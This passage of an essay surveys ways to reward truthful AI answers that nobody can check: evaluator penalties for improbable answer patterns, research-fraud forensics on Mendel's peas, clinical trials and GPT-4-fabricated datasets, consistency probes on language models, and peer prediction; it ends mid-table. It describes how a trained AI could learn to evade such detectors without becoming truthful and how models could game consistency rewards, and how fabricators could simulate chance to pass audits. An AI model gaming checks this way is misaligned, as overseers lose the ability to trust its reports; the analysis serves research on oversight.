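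Pattern penalties are also weak on such questions. If the evaluator is 99 percent sure of each of 1,000 independent answers, it gives the vector of its most likely answers a probability of about 1 in 23,000. That is too high for a list of a million tests to penalise the vector, so an evaluation simulator passes. At that confidence, the evaluator would need more than 1,800 questions to penalise it.

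The larger drawback, which the commenter also acknowledged, is that the AI gets no training on subjects where people are uncertain, and might never learn to answer questions about them. Evaluators most need the AI's help with these questions. Training only on the other subjects also still rewards the direct translator and the human simulator equally.

### Correcting the evaluator

Other remedies are meant to improve the evaluator's probabilities. The simplest is to relabel them. If statements that the evaluator gives a 70 percent chance turn out to be true 60 percent of the time, it can report 60 percent instead.

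To estimate its probabilities accurately enough, the evaluator needs nearly as many outcomes from similar questions as there are questions in the test. If the real rate were 60 percent and the evaluator knew this exactly, it could penalise counts more than 40 away from 600 in 1,000 answers and keep false alarms at about 1 percent. If it estimated the rate from 1,000 past outcomes, it would have to allow about 56 either way for the same false alarm rate, and with only 100 past outcomes, about 132. Lichtenstein and colleagues found a related problem in simulations. A person who said 80 percent when 70 percent would be right, and 20 percent when 35 percent would be right, could look perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test up to half the time.

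Relabelling also assumes that errors on checked questions resemble errors on questions nobody can check. Training studies give reason to doubt this. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that the benefits of calibration training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Cotra's reply to the 2022 comment mentioned tools for reducing bias. One simple tool is to have people write down reasons before they state a probability. Koriat and colleagues analysed results from 68 people who answered ten questions as usual and then ten more after listing reasons for and against both options. Overconfidence dropped from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points. Going by these averages, an evaluator could ask about 2,500 questions instead of 240 before the evidence against the truth reached 100 to 1.

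A second experiment with 200 volunteers tested which reasons mattered. Writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration, while writing one in favour didn't. But the effect was smaller, with overconfidence falling only from 7.4 to 5.2 points among those who wrote a reason against. The method also works only if people can think of the relevant objection, which a manager who has never heard of the bad batch can't do.

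An AI assistant might raise objections that people miss, or give better probabilities itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in 2026 that the best AI forecasters were slightly behind the best humans and would match them in about six months. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI models had already matched top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a public leaderboard.

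In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes what those scores mean. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Good scores on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the market price. An evaluator asking about a hacked vault camera would have no market to consult, because nobody could find out who had won the bets.

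An assistant that forecasts well on checkable questions could still give poor probabilities on the rest. If people train it by rewarding advice they find convincing, it has an incentive to repeat their mistakes, just as the AI it is supposed to help judge does.

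## How improbable patterns expose invented data

People who audit research data have much the same task as the evaluator in the 2022 scheme. They have a list of reported numbers, they usually can't repeat the measurements, and they look for patterns that genuine data would almost never show. Their results are field evidence for the commenter's hunch that untruthful answers tend to have some simple, improbable property. (The calculations below about the evaluator's tests, Mendel's extreme plants, the motors and the mislabelled table come from no source.)

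### Pea counts that fit too well

In 1866 Gregor Mendel published the garden pea counts that became the basis of genetics. His theory predicts three round seeds for every wrinkled one. He reported 5,474 round seeds out of 7,324, while the theory predicts 5,493. The difference of 19 is about half a standard deviation, so this count alone is not odd.

Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, combined the results of all the experiments using the chi-square statistic, a sum of squared deviations from the expected results, scaled so that each independent comparison contributes 1 on average. Mendel's data allow 84 comparisons, so the sum should be around 84, but it is only 41.6. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, reproduce Fisher's figures, which imply that genuine experiments would fit the expected results this well or better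 about 7 times in 100,000. Their own simulation of a million repetitions gave 2 in 100,000.

Fisher argued that most people underestimate how often large deviations arise by chance, so the data they invent agree too closely with expectation. He concluded that someone had falsified the data from most of the experiments, and suggested that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have deceived him.

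The evaluator's range of 600 to 800 yeses would never catch this kind of invention, because it penalises only counts too far from 700. But the evaluator could also penalise a fit that is too good. If an AI gave exactly the expected 14 yeses in each of 50 groups of 20 questions, the evaluator would give that pattern a probability of about 1 in $10^{36}$.

Fisher also found counts that agreed with a mistaken prediction. To find out whether a plant carried a hidden trait, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and checked whether any showed it. A carrier has a 5.6 percent chance of producing ten offspring without the trait, so this method counts some carriers as non-carriers. Mendel overlooked the problem and expected 200 non-carriers among 600 plants. The method should have given about 222, but he reported 201. Fisher combined this result with a later experiment that seemed to have the same flaw,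 and calculated that a deviation this large in Mendel's favour would occur only once in 444 trials.

If someone adjusted these counts, that person acted like an evaluation simulator by reporting numbers that fit what Mendel believed. An evaluator who shared Mendel's mistake would have seen nothing wrong with 201, but Fisher noticed because he understood the experiment better than Mendel did.

### Whether anyone falsified the peas

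Pires and Branco accept Fisher's arithmetic but offer a more innocent explanation. If Mendel repeated any experiment whose fit was among the worst 20 percent or so, and reported only the better result, a fit at least as good as his would occur about a third of the time. Mendel's paper gives this some support. He described repeating one experiment that fitted badly, although he reported both results. He also mentioned several other experiments without giving their counts.

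An AI that has to answer a fixed list of questions can't leave out the answers that fit badly, so it couldn't use this excuse.

Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, reject the accusation altogether. They point out that Mendel didn't say how many offspring he grew in the later experiment. He could have recognised the trait from the leaf markings of seedlings, and so checked many more than ten. They also add four plants that Mendel had described as extremes and earlier analysts had left out. The chi-square total is then between 86 and 91, against an expected 88.

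This second argument is weaker than it looks. Mendel picked those four plants from about 500 because they were extreme, and they contribute about 41 to the total, whereas four randomly chosen plants would contribute about 4. Ellis and colleagues reply that the example plants in the earlier analyses weren't a random selection either. But if all the individual plants are left out, Fisher's total is 29 against an expected 64, so the fit is still too good.

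The pattern in Mendel's counts is real, but its cause is still disputed 160 years after he published. The pattern is also less improbable than it sounds by the standards of the 2022 scheme. An evaluator with a list of a million tests would accept the counts, though one with a list of only a hundred would penalise them.

### Averages that can't occur

Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, describe a check that works without assumptions about how the data arose. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, the total is also a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21, so a paper that reports an average of 5.19 for these people must contain a mistake.

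The lift manager could use the same arithmetic. If the AI reported that 31 percent of 28 motors had worn bearings, he would know without opening any of them that the figure was wrong, because 8 motors would be 29 percent and 9 would be 32 percent.

The check is weaker for larger groups because more averages are possible. When a paper gives averages to two decimal places, a mistyped average for a group of 75 people has a 75 percent chance of being possible anyway. Six such averages all pass only 18 percent of the time, so the check, like the evaluator's tests, is more powerful when there are more numbers to test. For groups of 100 or more, it detects nothing at that level of precision.

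Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible number, and 16 had more serious problems. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles, and nine authors provided data or enough detail for a check.

All nine articles contained real reporting errors, but Brown and Heathers didn't report fabrication in any of them. One author had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet. Others had given the wrong number of participants or forgotten that some people skipped a question. In one article, Brown and Heathers had misread how the authors calculated a measure, though they also found separate errors there. Authors with something to hide may have been less willing to share their data, so these nine cases don't rule out fabrication among the other twelve.

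The test's inventors made a similar slip in their preprint. Their invented example of an honest report has an average of 4.27 for 27 people. No whole-number total gives that average, since 115 divided by 27 is 4.26 and 116 divided by 27 is 4.30.

The impossible averages show that something in an article is false, but not that anyone lied. This may be enough for a scheme that rewards truth, since a careless false answer should lose reward too. An auditor looking for fraud, however, needs to know how often honest authors' articles fail such tests. Crone (2025) found no earlier research on how well the available methods distinguish fraudulent articles from legitimate ones, and set out to test four of them on retracted psychology papers.

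### Patients who were too alike or too different

Reports of clinical trials usually begin with a table of each treatment group's average age, weight and so on. If the researchers assigned patients at random, only chance makes the groups differ, so an auditor can work out how large the differences should be. In invented data, the differences may be too small or too large.

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, used this principle to expose Yoshitaka Fujii, an anaesthesiologist. Journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers. Carlisle then screened 5,087 trials from eight journals in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). He calculated how improbable each trial's baseline table was, using a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

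Of the 5,015 trials that no journal had retracted, 82 crossed this threshold. Chance would have produced about one if all Carlisle's assumptions had held. But only 8 of the 72 retracted trials crossed it, and 7 of those were by Fujii and his colleagues. The test missed the other 64, though journals had retracted some trials for inadequate ethical approval, not invented data.

Carlisle found more by looking at several papers from the same author. Using a threshold of 1 in 100 in at least two trials, he identified Fujii and two other authors with retracted trials, Joachim Boldt and Scott Reuben. He also identified 21 authors whose trials no journal had retracted.

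For 43 of the unretracted trials, the calculated probability was below 1 in $10^{15}$. A labelling mistake can produce a probability this low, so it is not near-certain proof of fraud. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and its paper gives the standard error of each average but labels it the standard deviation. The standard error is ten times smaller, so a chance difference between the groups looks ten times too large. A difference that should occur about one time in three then appears to have a probability below 1 in $10^{22}$.

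Carlisle lists several other innocent causes, including correlation between the measurements. If heavier patients also have larger waists, one chance difference in body size appears in two rows of the table. An auditor who treats those rows as independent could mistake a 1 in 100 coincidence for a 1 in 10,000 one. The lift manager made the same kind of mistake when he ignored the possibility of a bad batch of bearings.

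Of the roughly 90 trials that Carlisle flagged, journals later retracted at least 10 and corrected six, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*. Some of the others had innocent explanations, as the limbic's *How one anaesthetist is fighting international medical research fraud* notes. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because a flagged trial that wasn't retracted may still have been unsound.

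The best-known case was PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. After Carlisle flagged it, the researchers checked their records and found that randomisation had gone wrong for 21 percent of the participants, according to *What does the PREDIMED trial retraction and reboot mean* (2018). They had enrolled some members of the same household without randomising them and had assigned other participants according to their clinic. The journal retracted the paper and published a new analysis with similar results. The researchers seem to have believed their original claim of full randomisation, although it was false.

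The PREDIMED researchers had records that could settle the question, but the evaluator in the 2022 scheme would have to penalise the answers based on the pattern alone.

### Data invented by GPT-4

In November 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could invent a clinical dataset comparing two kinds of cornea transplant. They told the model which conclusion the data should support, and it generated partly random values to fit, as Hanson describes in a trade magazine.

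Nature's news team asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. According to the news story, reposted on AIScholar, they found many participants whose recorded sex didn't match the one an auditor would expect. So many mismatches would be very improbable in real patient records and can be described briefly, so they are the kind of property the 2022 commenter had in mind. Wilkinson added that earlier versions of the model had produced data without realistic relationships between variables.

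A blogger who obtained the dataset argued in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* that producing a credible fake was much harder than the news story implied. The blogger also said they would not expect a strong correlation between patients' eyesight before and after surgery. If so, an auditor who penalised a weak correlation could also penalise genuine data.

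More recently, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, used custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user adapts to a particular task, and concluded that sufficiently sophisticated ones can fabricate datasets that pass forensic analysis as authentic. According to Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*, the datasets had far fewer signs of fabrication after the custom model refined them, and four looked completely authentic.

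The signs that auditors found in 2023 won't always appear in data invented by language models. In the 2025 study, refinement removed many of them, but the data still described patients who didn't exist.

### Fabricators who know the tests

Most of the people these audits caught had no reason to prepare for them. Carlisle's method didn't exist when the problems with Boldt's and Reuben's papers were discovered, and nobody working in Mendel's garden could have known about a statistical test developed decades later.

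John Loadsman and Tim McCulloch, who wrote an editorial to accompany Carlisle's 2017 study, warned that dishonest authors could adapt. Retraction Watch (2017) quotes them as saying this would be "quite easy to achieve", though they declined to explain how. Andrew Klein, the journal's editor, replied that plagiarism software is freely available too, yet his journal still receives plagiarised papers every week. He also thought natural variation was extremely difficult to imitate.

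Klein's first point is about people who don't check their work against a known test. The second is true of someone who makes up numbers by hand, but a computer can easily generate chance variation. A fabricator could simulate realistic patients, assign them to groups at random and calculate the averages, as a posterior sampler would if it wrote a clinical trial. The differences between the groups would then really be due to chance, and every average would be arithmetically possible.

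Audits can't measure how many fabricators already do something similar, because those who do it well don't get caught. The audits show that some invented data have simple, improbable properties, but not that most do.

The auditors also had unusually reliable probabilities. Fisher derived his from the laws of inheritance, Carlisle from random assignment, and Brown and Heathers from division. Uncertainty about how many seedlings Mendel checked, or how closely two measurements were related, was still enough to put an accusation in doubt. An evaluator who relies on human judgement about less familiar subjects would usually start with less reliable probabilities.

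An AI trained under the 2022 scheme would have far more practice at avoiding detection than any of these fabricators. A dishonest researcher may submit a few papers a year and never learn which details looked suspicious. Over many rounds of training, the AI would lose reward whenever the evaluator detected a pattern, so it could learn to avoid the patterns without learning to tell the truth.

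## Experiments that penalise inconsistent answers from language models

Logic is an even safer source of probabilities than the ones that auditors of research data relied on. A claim and its negation can't both be true, so an AI that affirms both has given at least one false answer, whatever the evaluator believes about the subject. Researchers have tried this penalised property on real language models more often than any other. (The calculations below about contradictions, search steps, traders' prices and belief changes come from no source.)

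### Why a contradiction needs no calibrated evaluator

Suppose the lift manager asks of each motor whether the bearing is worn and, elsewhere in the list, whether it is free of wear. If the AI answers "yes" to both questions about motor 14, he can penalise it without knowing how common worn bearings are, even if there has been a bad batch. Any beliefs that obey the laws of probability give a contradiction zero probability, so penalising it does not add to the risk of a false alarm.

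Whoever applies the penalty needs to know which statements are negations of each other, and identifying them takes some care. "The diamond is in the vault" and "a thief has the diamond" look like negations, but both are false if a fire destroyed the diamond.

The drawback is that an AI can easily avoid contradicting itself. With 1,000 questions and their 1,000 negations, $2^{1000}$ answer vectors contain no contradiction, and only one of them is true. The full 2022 scheme left about $2^{881}$. The extra vectors include the one that the counts were meant to catch, which answers yes to all 1,000 questions and no to all their negations. An AI can call every bearing sound as long as it also says that every bearing is free of wear. An AI that reverses every true answer also avoids contradiction.

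Other logical relations rule out some false answers. Suppose bearing 14 is worn, bearing 15 is sound, and the manager also asks whether both are worn. An AI that reverses every answer says that 14 is sound and that both are worn, which is a contradiction. But no logical relation can rule out a false account that could have been true. The Alignment Research Center raised the same objection to consistency requirements in its 2022 contest.

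### Looking for consistency inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied the idea of penalising inconsistency to a model's internal activity instead of its answers. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which may reflect whether the text is true even when the model goes on to write something false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for that information without labelled answers.

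It starts from questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from each, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both. The most obvious difference between them is the last word, so the method removes it by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". A probe, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, then turns the activations of each text into a probability that the text is true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the one for the "No" text, the method adjusts the weights to minimise the average over all questions of

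$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 meets this condition, but its second term is 0.25. If the probe gives both texts a probability of 0, the second term is zero but the first is 1. The total is zero only when the probe gives one text a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

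Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, the probe got an average of 71.2 percent of the answers right, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. They also tested the effect of putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models still answered as well as before, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

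The formula gives the same total for the truth and its exact reverse, because swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the total unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the better reading, and described how conjunctions could in principle show which reading was true without labels.

They expected few features of a model other than truth to have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups has it. For example, a probe could give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ to questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse to all others. Both terms would then be zero for every question, so no probe could do better, even though this one contains no information about the answers.

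A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Start with any probe and pick the questions whose answers you want to change. For those questions, replace both probabilities $p$ with $1-p$. The probe now gives the answers you wanted, and its loss is the same as before. (This holds for a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that the method would find one. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with real film reviews, which the probe should sort into positive and negative. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

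A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice, who judged each review positive or negative at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes did well on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task.

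The consistency requirement may also have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, does not use consistency but gave mostly the same answers as contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that it was 97 to 98 percent as effective in the original experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to exclude random words but not people's opinions. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that there would be only a few such sets, so that someone could list them and pick out the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many. However, their experiments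 don't prove that the probes found beliefs. As they point out, the probe in the film review experiment might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text.

Subtracting averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent may not be which one is true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this by sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting averages within each, which should also remove distractions such as "Banana".

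### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which looks for a set of labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. If solutions to maths problems are correctly labelled "true" or "false", a model that recognises correct mathematics should be able to guess each label from all the others. Guessing should be harder if the labels are random.

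For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

$P_\theta$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label after seeing the other labelled examples. A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to follow instructions. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true". The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50, so contradictions have little effect on the score. Raising the probability of one label from 50 to 90 percent adds 29 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2. The method therefore also repairs contradictions directly.

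Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labelled, and chooses the label that the model considers likeliest given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
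4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

The last rule helps the search recover from bad initial labels. With the published settings, the search has a 61 percent chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points at the first step, and a 2 percent chance after 1,000 steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately. In one measurement, the search needed two to four steps per example on average. After the search, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

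The table shows the resulting accuracy, in percent, on four tasks: judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on given labels | Training on GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
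|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Blog authors | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 | not tested |

Without labels or examples, the pretrained models had scored about 48 percent on GSM8K, 60 on TruthfulQA and 50 on Alpaca. The method's results were so close to those from training on correct labels that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiment with the labels deleted from the file, and one of them reproduced the finding with different code and a different model.

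The blog task comes closest to the case where an evaluator can't check the answers, because the five people whom Wen and colleagues hired got only about 60 percent right. Training on their labels would have passed their errors on to the model. The TruthfulQA result is also encouraging, because a model that reproduced popular beliefs would do badly on that benchmark, so the labels must mostly have been correct. But people had already written down the correct answers, and a model could have learned from those texts which beliefs are misconceptions. The Alpaca result is weaker evidence about truth, since its "correct" answers are the majority opinion of four people.

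Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. The assistant did as well on average as one trained from high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from a third reward model, so this experiment doesn't directly measure truthfulness.

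The method fails when the pretrained model has no strong idea of the concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. As they intended, the method did no better than guessing. The search can also fail by giving every example the same label, because uniform labels are easy to predict. Without the consistency rule, this almost always happened on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA.

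This second failure resembles the thousand yeses. The main term of the score is close to the log-probability reward that the 2022 commenter rejected, but it uses the model's probabilities instead of the evaluator's. It therefore also favours the most likely answers. The method works when the other labels make the model nearly certain and that certainty is justified. Unlike the 2022 scheme, it does not penalise answers that are simple, predictable and false.

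*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a theory of this kind of method. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, so more coherent behaviours have a shorter description when the pretrained model supplies the code. One of its theorems is that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model's probabilities closely approximate the process that generated the data. The commenter had to make a similar assumption about the evaluator's beliefs. The assumption may be more plausible for a pretrained model, which is trained on far more text than any evaluator has read, but it is just as hard to check for questions that nobody can answer.

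### When something else is more prominent than truth

Standard benchmarks favour these methods because correctness is usually the most noticeable difference between the examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without this advantage. They tested contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and several other methods. In place of internal coherence maximisation, they used a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels the examples, using its previous labels as a guide. Earlier work had found the two about equally accurate.

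In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement distracts the model more because it is more prominent. Agreement is also the worst of the three distractions for an evaluator, because a method that follows the opinion in the prompt could easily follow the evaluator's.

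Political leaning had an even stronger effect. The researchers used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, that had separate labels for accuracy and political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched political stance better than accuracy. The exception was a method that combined many directions found by principal component analysis.

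A second difficulty is that true and false answers may be very unevenly balanced. In Canavan and colleagues' example, a method must recognise malicious computer commands after training on commands that are 99 or 100 percent safe. They measured the chance that it would rank a random malicious sequence of commands as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 50 percent. No method that learned from these commands scored above 75 percent. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is greater scored 87 percent with the larger of two models, but 67 percent with the smaller. The lift manager's problem is milder, because nine in ten of his bearings are sound.

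The methods also gave overconfident scores on questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, hoping for extreme scores on the maths and middling scores on the value judgements. Every method they tested spread its scores about as widely on both.

Combining several probes, or adding some labelled easy questions, sometimes helped, but not reliably. A few tests of the cluster repair didn't change the overall results. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and did not include methods that retrain the whole model. In Wen and colleagues' work, coherence maximisation did better with larger models, so a current model might resist some of these distractions, but an evaluator who can't check the answers couldn't tell if it failed to.

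### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

The tests described so far treat two answers as either consistent or contradictory, but probabilities can be slightly inconsistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how inconsistent they are by treating a model's forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculating the profit a trader could make whatever the outcome.

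Suppose a model gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening. The trader moves the first price down to 44.9 percent and the second to 55.1 percent, so that they add up to 100. In the kind of market that Paleka and colleagues use, moving a price from $q$ to $p$ pays $\log(p/q)$ if the claim turns out to be true and $\log\big((1-p)/(1-q)\big)$ if it is false. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.107 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't happen, he gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. Either way he makes about 0.01. For a claim with probability $a$ and a negation with probability $b$, the guaranteed profit is

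$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

The measure penalises the same gap more heavily when a forecast is close to 0 or 100 percent. Forecasts of 89 percent and 1 percent also add up to ten points less than 100, but the trader's profit is 0.057, more than five times as much. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

They applied ten checks to forecasts about real events from 2024. The checks covered negation, paraphrases, implications, and rules for combining probabilities, such as the rule that the probability of $A$ times the probability of $B$ given $A$ must equal the probability of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check more than half the time.

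Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between average profit and squared forecasting error was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule about conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 and 0.71. For simple negation, it was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the less consistent models were if anything more accurate. Part of the overall correlation arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the same forecasting errors only a little less strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38.

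Paleka and colleagues then built a system to enforce consistency. It asks a model for forecasts on several logically related questions, works out the trader's best prices, and uses those as the new forecasts. This made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the checks they enforced, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

The example above shows why accuracy might not improve. If the event has a 90 percent chance, moving the first forecast from 50 to 44.9 percent removes the inconsistency but makes the forecast worse. Paleka and colleagues also note that a model could pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50 percent to everything. They warn that a model trained on consistency might learn to score well on the measure without forecasting any better. Consistency can therefore be useful for comparing models not trained to be consistent, but still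 be a poor reward.

### Changes of belief that are predictable

Consistency also applies to beliefs at different times. If someone thinks an event has a 60 percent chance but expects to think 70 percent after an hour's reflection, she already has reason to say 70 percent. A rational person can expect her estimate to change, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Probability theorists call this the martingale property.

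He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test whether language models have it. A second model reads the reasoning and rates how strongly it supports a claim at each stage. The researchers then fit a straight line to the changes,

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before the change and $\Delta b$ is the change. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. It should be near zero for a rational reasoner, and it is positive if strong beliefs tend to get stronger and weak ones weaker.

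He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about values, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for values. A score of 0.103 means that, at each reasoning step, a belief that starts at 80 percent moves up by about 6 percentage points relative to one that starts at 20 percent. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

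A positive score doesn't always indicate bias. If a model's first guesses were too cautious, good reasoning would make them more extreme and produce a positive score. He and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. On forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, and a score of 0.04 already corresponded to forecasts worse than always saying 50 percent. They say they did not demonstrate the same link for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

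If the score were used as a reward, a model could exploit it by never changing its answer, which scores exactly zero. He and colleagues left training on it for future work. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a later online post, reports preliminary experiments with this score, a version of mutual predictability for free text, and several other measures of truth-seeking. Training a model to do better on one measure seldom helped on another, and was useless or harmful about half the time. None of the training signals taken from other measures made forecasts more accurate. Rewarding the model by squared error once the outcomes were known did, but that requires checking the answers.

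## Rewards for agreement between respondents

Consistency tests compare one model's answers with each other. An evaluator can also put the same question to several respondents and pay each one according to how her answer relates to the others', which economists call peer prediction. They developed it for people such as product reviewers, whose reports nobody can check. It requires no true answers, and unlike the 2022 scheme it requires no calibrated evaluator. (The calculations below about the lift AIs, and the average payments in the plumber example, come from no source.)

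### Why plain agreement rewards the expected answer

The simplest scheme pays two respondents whenever their answers match. In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game that works this way: two players label the same picture and score if they choose the same word. Such a game doesn't bring out private knowledge, as Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 reward schemes. If a player recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will, she does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

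Suppose the lift manager uses two AIs to read the vibration traces. One bearing in ten is worn. Each AI recognises a worn bearing 80 percent of the time and mistakes a sound one for worn 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each AI then reads "worn" for 17 percent of the bearings. When one reads "worn", the other agrees only 43 percent of the time, because sound bearings are so common that more than half of all "worn" readings are mistakes.

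If the manager awards one point for a match, an AI that has read "worn" expects 0.43 points for reporting "worn" and 0.57 for reporting "sound", even if the other AI is honest, so it reports "sound". If both AIs always report "sound", they match on every motor, while honest reports match on only 81 percent of motors.

### Paying more for rare agreement

The manager can correct this by paying more when the AIs agree on a rarer answer. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, describes one such scheme, the Peer Truth Serum. It pays nothing for a mismatch, and for a match on answer $x$ it pays

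$$\frac{1}{R(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the share of $x$ among other respondents' answers to many similar questions. With honest AIs, a match on "worn" pays 1/0.17, or 5.88 points, and a match on "sound" pays 1/0.83, or 1.20. The table shows what an AI expects to earn if the other one is honest.

| The AI reads | Plain agreement: says "worn" | Plain agreement: says "sound" | Peer Truth Serum: says "worn" | Peer Truth Serum: says "sound" |
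|---|---|---|---|---|
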